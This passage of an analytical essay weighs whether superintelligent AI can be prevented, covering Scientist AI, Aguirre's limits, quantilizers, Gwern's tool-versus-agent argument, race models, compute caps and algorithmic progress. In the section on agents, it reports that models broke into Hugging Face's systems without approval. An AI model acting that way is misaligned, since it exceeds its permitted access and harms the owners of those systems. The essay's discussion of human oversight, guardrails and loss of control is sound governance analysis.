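Even if the safety case is correct, Scientist AI would not prevent superintelligence. A predictor that could judge any scientific hypothesis, proof or design far better than human experts would be superintelligent by most definitions, even if it had no goals. Bengio and colleagues say that more computing power should make the system both more accurate and safer, which gives developers a reason to keep enlarging it. They say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so a guardrail for a superintelligent agent would have to be superintelligent too. They also propose using Scientist AI to help people work out whether safe superintelligent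 agents can be built, and how.

### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that this combination would let machines replace people altogether, and that developers should build systems that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but does only one thing. A protein-folding program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general but acts only when prompted.

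Aguirre doesn't expect developers to respect this boundary voluntarily. He would set legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and enforce them partly through security features in the chips. Companies whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. Companies whose systems lacked at least one of the properties would have some legal protection.

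The rule about three properties might not prevent superintelligence, because a system with little autonomy could satisfy it while being general and far more intelligent than any person. Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to add later. Generality and intelligence come from expensive training, but a user can give a finished model more autonomy by connecting it to other software and letting it act without approval for each step. Separate tools could also supply each other's missing properties, and Aguirre himself wants people to combine tools into larger systems, though under human oversight.

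The limits on computing power would therefore be the main means of prevention, and the three properties mainly determine which systems deserve the strictest treatment. Aguirre doesn't call for a permanent ban, and he allows that humanity might choose to build more powerful and independent systems once it knows how to do so safely.

### Quantilizers

Another approach lets a system act but stops it from looking for the best possible action. An AI that always picks the highest-scoring option will exploit any flaw in the scoring that gives a bad option the highest score. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed choosing at random among the high-scoring options instead.

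A quantilizer uses a score for each action, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour, for example what a sensible person might do. The system ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability.

With a thousand ordinary actions, all equally likely, and q set to 10%, the system picks at random from the hundred that score highest. If one of the thousand would be a disaster, ordinary behaviour has a 0.1% chance of causing it. The system picks the disastrous action 1% of the time, ten times as often, if it is among the top hundred, and never picks it otherwise. An AI that maximised the score would choose the disastrous action every time if it scored highest.

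The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

With q at 10%, the factor is ten. The method's main attraction is that this guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. But the guarantee depends on the safety of the ordinary behaviour the method starts from, and small risks add up. A hundred independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The factors also multiply when the system chooses step by step. If it picks each of six steps from the best 10%, a particular harmful sequence could become a million times as likely as under ordinary behaviour.

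Of all these designs, the quantilizer comes closest to limiting ability directly. If the ordinary actions are human ones, a system with q at 10% acts about as well as people do in their best 10% of attempts. To get a result that people achieve once in a million attempts, its owner would have to set q near one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow harm to become a million times as likely. An owner who wants superhuman results therefore has to give up most of the safety. However, the method does not stop its owner from lowering q, or from running many copies at high speed.

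### Why tools might not stay tools

Designs that leave out agency will matter little if customers and developers keep adding it back. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, because AIs with agency are more profitable and learn better.

The economic half of the argument is that having a person approve each action slows the whole process. Suppose an AI takes one second to propose a decision and a person takes a minute to check it. Making the AI sixty times faster would save less than a second out of 61, but removing the person would make the process 61 times as fast. In some fields the person also adds mistakes. Grandmasters who played chess with computer help at first chose most of the moves themselves, then mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking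 on the wrong square. Gwern argues more generally that people want results rather than advice, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it.

Competition can also lead people to give up control without deciding to. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive's own AI keeps giving good advice, and soon the executive's job is clicking "yes, go ahead".

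Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a learner that chooses its own questions can need far fewer of them. Suppose a machine must find the point between 0 and 1 where some material starts to fail. If it chooses each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and locate the point to within a thousandth in ten tests. With random tests, it would need about a thousand. Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels, from networks that decide which part of an image to examine up to networks that design their own successors. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

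This second half of the argument shows that selecting what to compute and what to study helps learning, but not that the finished system must have goals or act without anyone's approval. A network that concentrates on one corner of an image, for example, is making a choice, but it isn't pursuing anything in the outside world.

Drexler makes roughly this reply. He separates the process of developing AI from the products that result, and argues that automated research can improve AI quickly without relying on self-improving agents. People could guide and monitor that research from outside its central loop, so they wouldn't slow it down. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. One reason to believe him is that the delay from human approval matters less when the rest of the work is slow. Someone who takes a day to approve a ten-week laboratory experiment adds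 less than 2% to its length. But a trader who spends a minute checking each order would lose to any unsupervised rival.

Bengio and colleagues answer the argument about learning differently. Their system could suggest the experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty, and people would decide which to run. It could also train on examples generated by its own world model. Both sides cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Gwern points out that it reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman only when it started playing against itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could play endless practice games because it had a perfect model of the rules, which fit on a page of code. The two accounts are compatible, since all of AlphaGo's practice happened inside a computer. It is still uncertain whether an AI can learn a good enough model of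 chemistry or economics to practise in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues largely agree with Gwern on the economic argument. They write that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more agentic AI, and that only global coordination can stop this. They hope limits will be easier to agree on if a safer design already provides most of the benefits.

Neither outcome of this dispute would prevent superintelligence. If Gwern is right, agents will outcompete designs without agency, and if Drexler is right, those designs will survive and become superintelligent as services.

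### From answering to acting

In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that practically every existing program ran as a tool or could easily do so. In March 2025, Aguirre still listed autonomy among the abilities in which AI lagged, but the major companies were putting huge resources into it and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

By the end of 2026 these companies' models could rewrite large programs and operate ordinary computers, and some had broken into Hugging Face's systems without anyone's approval.

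These cases show what agents can do, but not how much AI use involves acting, and many people may still mostly ask questions. Agents also don't always work alone. A mathematician, for example, guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But the same models can usually both answer questions and act, so a company that sells a chatbot already has most of what it needs to sell an agent. This supports Gwern's view that the boundary is easy to cross.

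LawZero is itself looking for a safe way to extend Scientist AI to agents, work it described in July 2026 as part of its current research. In its design, separate code that people can inspect handles any searching or tool use, and the predictor blocks steps that look too dangerous.

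## Why the transition would be hard to prevent

A capability cap or a safer design prevents superintelligence only if every developer able to build a superintelligent system accepts it. Step 7 of the argument is that this is hard to achieve. Developers gain by building more capable systems, and better algorithms weaken any fixed limit.

### What the next step pays

A company can move towards superintelligence without wanting it. Aguirre points out that AGI could replace workers one for one, and that a business unwilling to pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool would pay that much to replace an employee. Labour costs are a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, so even a modest share of those costs would bring in trillions.

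Companies would still have an incentive to improve AI after it reached human level. If one company sells an AI that works like a competent engineer, its rival can win customers with one that works like an excellent engineer. In some fields, only relative ability counts. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, and last year's model may be no use against this year's. Governments have a similar motive. Aguirre believes that when military leaders discuss AGI in private, they ask how to get it first.

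### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

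Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

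Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

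s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

The race also becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to take less care over safety. This complicates enforcing a cap, because inspectors have to find out how capable each developer's systems are.

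If bounding an AI counts as a precaution, the model explains why developers who each prefer limits might still abandon them. But it assumes that somebody builds the AI, since even a team that takes every precaution still builds it. It also assumes that teams act separately. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone, but the model doesn't show whether rivals could reach such an agreement.

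### Rivalry between states

Allan Dafoe, director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues more broadly that competition forces societies to adopt powerful technologies. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he replies to an old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

A society can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else gains an advantage from it. Once one state uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must adopt it or risk losing resources to that state. Over time, the states with the most influence tend to be those that adopted it, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

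Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, its rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in the seventeenth century and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon to open Japan to trade, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

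Japan did without a useful weapon for two centuries, which Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, attributes to the sea making the country hard to invade. The example suggests that one country's restraint can last only while its rivals are unable or unwilling to exploit it. It is much weaker evidence about restraint that all the major powers share, because then no outsider has an advantage to exploit.

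The pressure also varies. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined and that a more global culture can weaken this kind of selection. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, from more than 90,000 observations, that countries adopted twenty key technologies in waves over the past two centuries. Samuel Bagg, a political scientist, thinks Darwinian ideas probably apply to human societies in some form, but doubts that social scientists need to change their methods much as a result. Dafoe's argument is more convincing about the long run than about what a few governments will do in the next ten years.

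### How a fixed cap loses force

Caps on training usually limit the number of arithmetic operations a training run can use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The limit is strict, since the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

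Better algorithms raise the effective compute of a training run that stays at the compute cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it grows by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776, over the same period.

The threefold rate comes from studies of image recognition and language models, which Genewein and colleagues use for their own forecast. The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 38 tests into one scale of ability. They model a system's ability C as:

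C = k × log F + b

By one estimate, better algorithms and data cut the computing needed to train a model to a given ability by a factor of about six each year. The estimate treats ability as k ln(F) + b, where F is the number of training operations, k is how much ability extra computing adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave a k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168). This figure is shaky, because the three families taken separately give about four, five and twenty, and the full range runs from one (no improvement) to fifty.

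Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of about tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. That rate probably overstates how fast a cap would weaken. One way to catch up with less compute is to train a small model on a larger one's answers, and Epoch AI notes that this doesn't take the small model beyond the larger one's level. If a cap kept everyone from building the larger model, developers wouldn't have its answers to train on.

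Scher and colleagues' draft allows the cap to be lowered over time, but a lower cap would be much harder to police. At the threefold rate, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to keep the same effect, which is below the level at which the draft currently requires any approval. The draft also lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those 16 would need about four years for a run of 10²⁴ operations but only six days for one of 4 × 10²¹.

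A better reply is that a cap also slows the improvement in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains depend on scale. The most important gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In small experiments of 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as the design it replaced, and its advantage grew steadily in larger experiments. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that became more effective as companies bought more chips.

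Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how this would affect a cap. As computing grew, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap would weaken by a factor of about 25 in five years, instead of 243. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had thought, and that there is less need for the restrictions on research that Scher and colleagues also propose.

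This is the best argument that caps can last, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations. They also left out the later stages of training, which now add much of a model's ability. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year even though the computing used to train them grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. A cap on computing would do little to stop companies from improving their data.

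Caps on the computing used to run models would weaken about as fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a cap that allowed 100,000 copies of an AGI would allow 24 million five years later.

### No obvious place to stop

Genewein and colleagues treat the path from AGI to superintelligence as a continuum, and expect a series of large changes to society rather than a single break. Their definitions of the two are far apart, and no threshold between them marks where an AI becomes dangerous or uncontrollable.

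Measurements of progress show no such point either. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but no score corresponds to "human" or "superintelligent". Even a sudden acceleration would be hard to recognise. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that contained no acceleration.

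Stopping would be politically difficult because each new model would look only slightly more capable than one that people already use without disaster. Anyone who wanted to stop would have to explain why this step is worse than the last.

A limit can work without a natural boundary, though. Countries enforce speed limits even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 70 miles an hour. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they set their threshold low and aim to stop development before AI can automate AI research. As a result, their cap forbids some things that are probably harmless. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times their limit.

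### One developer may be enough

If only the cautious developers stop, the others can continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The leading companies are also close together. In late 2025 the ten best models were within 0.2 units of one another on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about four months of progress.

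A limit may fail even if nearly every developer respects it. Suppose ten developers could build a superintelligence, and each has a 98% chance of respecting the limit in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten respect it is about 82% over one year and about 36% over five years.

The transition would be harder to prevent if more developers could bring it about, and their number is likely to grow. Dafoe argues that once computing becomes cheap enough, somebody will probably make a given breakthrough, because any doctoral student can then run the experiments. Companies also give their work away. Aguirre notes that Meta has argued for American leadership in AI while openly releasing its most powerful models, which makes them available to America's rivals.

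But a developer that breaks the limit still has to get from the best existing system to a superintelligent one without being stopped, and that could take years. The draft agreement provides for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting the project. One developer is therefore enough to bring about the transition only if it can work in secret, finish before others react, or resist their efforts to stop it.

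### The same work serves ordinary products

Genewein and colleagues argue that the trends that would turn today's AI abilities into a cheap commodity also help push the most advanced systems towards superintelligence, by making larger training runs and more copies affordable. For example, an algorithm that makes a medical assistant cheaper to run also lets a developer run more AI researchers. A government that wanted to stop the push towards superintelligence would therefore have to interfere with the trends that make today's AI abilities cheaper.

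Dafoe compares AI with nuclear energy in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. Nuclear power was useful, but economies could manage without it. He expects AI to be more like electricity, with uses in every industry, so the temptation to develop it is much greater than for most technologies with both civilian and military uses.

Still, a limit can leave out some of what the two kinds of work share. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models while restricting large training runs, and inspectors would check whether a group of chips is being used to run existing models or to carry out a large training run. Society would keep the benefits of existing AI but give up the better products that further training would have brought. That loss would grow every year, increasing the pressure to end the agreement.

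### Chips, money and self-interest

Advanced AI is easier to control than most software because training it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Only a few companies make them, so governments could track new chips as they leave the factory. Finding the chips that companies have already bought is harder. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, power consumption data, inspections, whistleblower reports and intelligence work to locate them.

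Few organisations can afford to train leading AI models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An agreement that covered a few dozen companies and their governments would include almost everyone who could train a leading model today.

This advantage shrinks over time. If the cost of a fixed piece of AI work keeps falling about 4.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $10 billion now would cost about $5 million in five years. If algorithms improve only at the slower rate implied by Forethought's figures, it would cost about $50 million. Many companies and nearly every government could afford either sum. But repeating today's best training run would not by itself produce a superintelligence, and restrictions on chips would make the run more expensive.

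The developers also share an interest in not losing control of what they build. Aguirre thinks each competitor is racing because it mistakenly expects a superintelligence to give it power, when the machine would take power from everyone. If they all believed this, the race model would no longer apply, because a team that expected its own success to be a disaster would have no reason to cut corners to win.

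The race can continue even if not every developer believes it can keep control. The developer most confident of this has the most reason to go on, even if it is wrong, and the others may then feel they have to follow. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has said he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. The danger may also seem remote at each step. A company can want to avoid an uncontrollable superintelligence and still expect its next model to be manageable and profitable.

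### Difficulty and impossibility

Most of these reasons show only that prevention would be difficult. Profit, the lack of a clear line and the overlap with ordinary products make a limit expensive or unpopular, but governments sometimes enforce expensive and unpopular rules. Competition is a stronger obstacle for a country acting alone, because its restraint can at most delay the transition if its rivals continue and are able to build superintelligence.

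Proving that even a worldwide limit must fail would require showing that a developer could build a superintelligence with so little computing that nobody would notice. Rapid gains in efficiency might eventually make that possible, but nobody has shown that they will, and the evidence that many gains depend on scale makes this less likely. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they also say that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

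Preventing superintelligence forever is also much harder than postponing it. Scher and colleagues want to postpone it, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. If a worldwide limit had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 61% chance of lasting fifty years but only a 13% chance of lasting two hundred.

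## How much room there is above human ability

If human ability were close to the maximum possible, an AGI could never become superintelligent and nobody would have to prevent it. Step 2 of the argument is that human ability is not close to the maximum. Chalmers defended this step mainly by pointing out that it would be a coincidence if the maximum were exactly at the human level. The theory of intelligence and the tasks in which machines have already overtaken people provide better evidence, although some recent experiments support doubters.

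### A scale of intelligence with a top

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to what an agent does and rewards it for doing well, such as a maze or a game of chess. The measure adds up an agent's results in all of them:

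intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of three and five bits. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or about 0.113, and a perfect agent would score about 0.156. The real sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

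Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when doing so raises that expected reward. Another agent can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but none does better on average.

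Human ability is just one point on this scale, with AIXI at the far end. But the scale doesn't show how far along it real machines can get. AIXI is incomputable, meaning no computer could ever run it, and the score itself is also incomputable. Legg and Hutter left limits on computing power out of their definition, reasoning that every real machine has such limits anyway. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests making the measure computable by giving less weight to environments that take a long time to compute, but the agents that result from such changes are still impractical.

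Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains. They also see a link to present systems, because developers train language models to predict, and a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They find no theoretical barrier that would stop current methods short of superintelligence, though they call the arguments for this incomplete. An average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure, since people only have to do well in this one.

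### Limits on any intelligence

Physics limits what any intelligence can do. No signal travels faster than light, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. Logic sets limits too, since neither a person nor a superintelligence could solve the halting problem. Other problems have solutions that may take too long to find. Three hundred yes-or-no choices, for instance, allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can try them all.

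Some knowledge also takes time to get, however clever the researcher is. A superintelligence would have to wait for the results of a drug trial unless it could simulate the patients accurately. In chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow quickly, better information helps surprisingly little. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Even knowing a system's rules exactly may not be enough. For some systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to follow the rules step by step, a difficulty Wolfram calls computational irreducibility in *Can AI Solve Science?*

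None of these limits lies at the human level. People are subject to all of them, and in some cases are far from reaching them. Nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second at best, and light is about three million times as fast. The mathematical limits mostly concern perfect or guaranteed answers, and good approximate answers often take much less computation. No computer will ever find perfect chess play by searching every possible game, but a program can beat everyone without playing perfectly. AI progress will probably level off somewhere, as Toby Ord of Oxford University accepts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but that level could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

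The ceiling also differs between tasks. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. The same may be true of forecasting the weather months ahead. For most important problems, nobody knows where the ceiling is. Genewein and colleagues point out that finding and running an approximate solution may be the only way to learn how good it can be, so they don't claim to know, for example, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

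### How long machines took to pass people

Chess programs played like weak amateurs in the 1960s and beat the world champion in 1997. By about 2009 a mobile phone could play better than any person. The research group AI Impacts (2020) measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several other tasks. Draughts programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Go programs also took more than 30 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). They passed the best players in 2017 and were still improving three years later. AI Impacts also found that programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. In recognising what is in a photograph, they took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one.

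AI's slow progress across the range of human ability in some tasks is some evidence against Chalmers's suggestion that the difference between Turing and an average human is fairly small on the scale of possible minds. Go programs, for example, took three decades to get from beginner to champion level. But years are a poor measure of distance, because computers became vastly faster over those decades and far more people came to work on AI.

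In chess, draughts and Go, programs kept improving after they matched the best human players. The best human play was therefore well short of the best possible play, though this doesn't show that the same is true of science or politics.

### Mathematics and other checkable work

Mathematics is a better test because it has no fixed set of moves. In May 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Genewein and colleagues list other results from that year. One is a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. In November, as Mowshowitz reports, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had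 been trying to prove since 1859.

AI has helped produce mathematics that the best people had failed to produce without it, but people still have something to add. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition, under which a system is superintelligent if a large group of people working with it would do no better than the system alone. Chess programs came close to this standard around 2017, when a computer could beat a human and computer playing as a team. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude far outpaced him near the end, so AI had not quite met the standard in mathematics.

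Proofs are also unusually easy to check. An AI can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail, and its developers can reward it for the ones that work. The historian Benjamin Breen sees a similar pattern in historical research. Breen used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to trace alchemical knowledge and decode seventeenth-century letters. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) concluded that these models do best when experts have already identified the problems, the sources are digitized and, most importantly, someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Breen expects historians who work with the models to make numerous advances, which was not true a year earlier.

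AI's strengths extend beyond games and proofs, but they seem to depend on answers that somebody can check. A superintelligence in the usual sense would also have to be far better than people at work such as running a government department, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right, and people may still disagree afterwards.

### The abstraction barrier

Another doubt is whether AI can invent new concepts or only use those it has learned from people. Genewein and colleagues use Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing framework, and creating a new framework, as the inventors of quantum theory did. AlphaGo's most famous move against the champion Lee Sedol surprised experts, but it was made within an existing game. Similarly, most new theorems belong to existing mathematics.

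Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed that AI systems can't take the last of these steps. On this view, computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because someone who experiences the world must first turn physical reality into symbols. An AI trained on human writing would inherit concepts like "force" and "cause" and could surpass people only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and treat it as an open question.

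Lerchner's underlying argument is about consciousness. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, summarises it as the claim that people confuse physical processes with abstract descriptions of them, and shows that earlier critics of AI, such as John Searle, made much the same point. Even if they are right that manipulating symbols can't make a machine conscious, an unconscious machine might still find a concept that predicts events better than existing ones, so the barrier needs separate evidence.

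Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning consciousness. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes deduction (drawing conclusions from premises) and induction (finding rules in large amounts of data) from abduction (inventing a new explanation). Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its premises because nothing more basic implied them. Zahavy thinks a language model could do the deductions if given Einstein's premises, but could not come up with the premises itself. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) extends the argument to Max Planck, whose assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts had no place in classical physics.

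This explains well what makes such discoveries hard. It is less convincing as a proof that language models can't make them, because developers now also train models by trial and error, and nobody knows what forms of reasoning such training can produce.

### Models that have read only old books

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a model on as much text as today's models use, but the text contained only what people knew before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Hassabis suggested an easier version in February 2026, with a cutoff of 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory.

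*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) reports a small-scale experiment close to the first version. A model with 110 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) was trained on English books without astronomy, then on astronomy from before Copernicus. Of its 1,680 answers, 4.0% raised the possibility that the Earth moves or that the Sun is at the centre, but nearly all its output was only partly coherent. The rate was higher, at 5.1%, for a version that hadn't been trained on the old astronomy, so that training evidently didn't lead the model to the idea. De Bernardis also had to include fairly recent books because too few medieval ones were available, and some modern astronomy may have survived the filtering.

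Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it some of the observations and ideas that led to quantum theory and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), citing a feature in *Nature*, reports that the model once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. The model failed most of the time, and it seemed to be imitating the language of old physics books without understanding them.

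Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from text published before 1931, is the largest model of this kind that its makers know of. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) showed such models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Even with a hundred attempts at each problem, the models solved only very simple ones. In one case, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. The models improve slowly as they get larger. Talkie also knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which shows that some later history had slipped into its training text. A leak like that would cast doubt on any discovery it made.

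These failures are weak evidence for a barrier, because the models are tiny by current standards. Nobody can run the test with a full-size model, because there is too little historical text. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is only enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and far less survives from before Newton.

An experiment with planets gives stronger evidence. In July 2026, 张 reports, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the data, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. It was a specialised model, however, and a general one that can write programs and test its guesses might do better.

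Results from research tasks are mixed. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents using models from late 2025 on scientific problems drawn from 30 papers. The agents faltered on papers newer than their training data, which suggests that some of their apparent skill was memory. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that a model trained on a fixed set of data can only extrapolate from the past, and will go wrong when past patterns no longer hold. The same is true of a physicist who can only read existing work, and the remedy for both is to let them do experiments.

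On the other side, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) finds that models make discoveries that go beyond their training data, and make more of them when more of the facts in that data appear only once. New facts are a smaller achievement than new concepts, but Mullainathan calls the refutation of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small abstractions of its own, even if it built on existing ideas in the literature.

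It also matters whether a superintelligence has to outperform individual experts or whole fields of them. A model that fails Hassabis's test may still be as inventive as most physicists, but physicists collectively did discover general relativity. To outperform whole fields, a superintelligence would need to produce new concepts at least occasionally.

If the barrier exists, developers might get past it by letting AI learn from sensors and experiments instead of from human writing. The AI would then have to test new concepts in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues think this could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of laboratory science, which would slow the transition without capping AI at the human level.

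### Feedback above the human level

Developers improve AI by measuring how well it does, and human judgement becomes a poor measure once the AI knows better than the judges. Suppose experts wrote an exam and 5% of the answers in their answer key were wrong. A system that was always right would score 95%, while one that repeated the experts' mistakes would score 100%, so training on that exam would reward repeating the mistakes.

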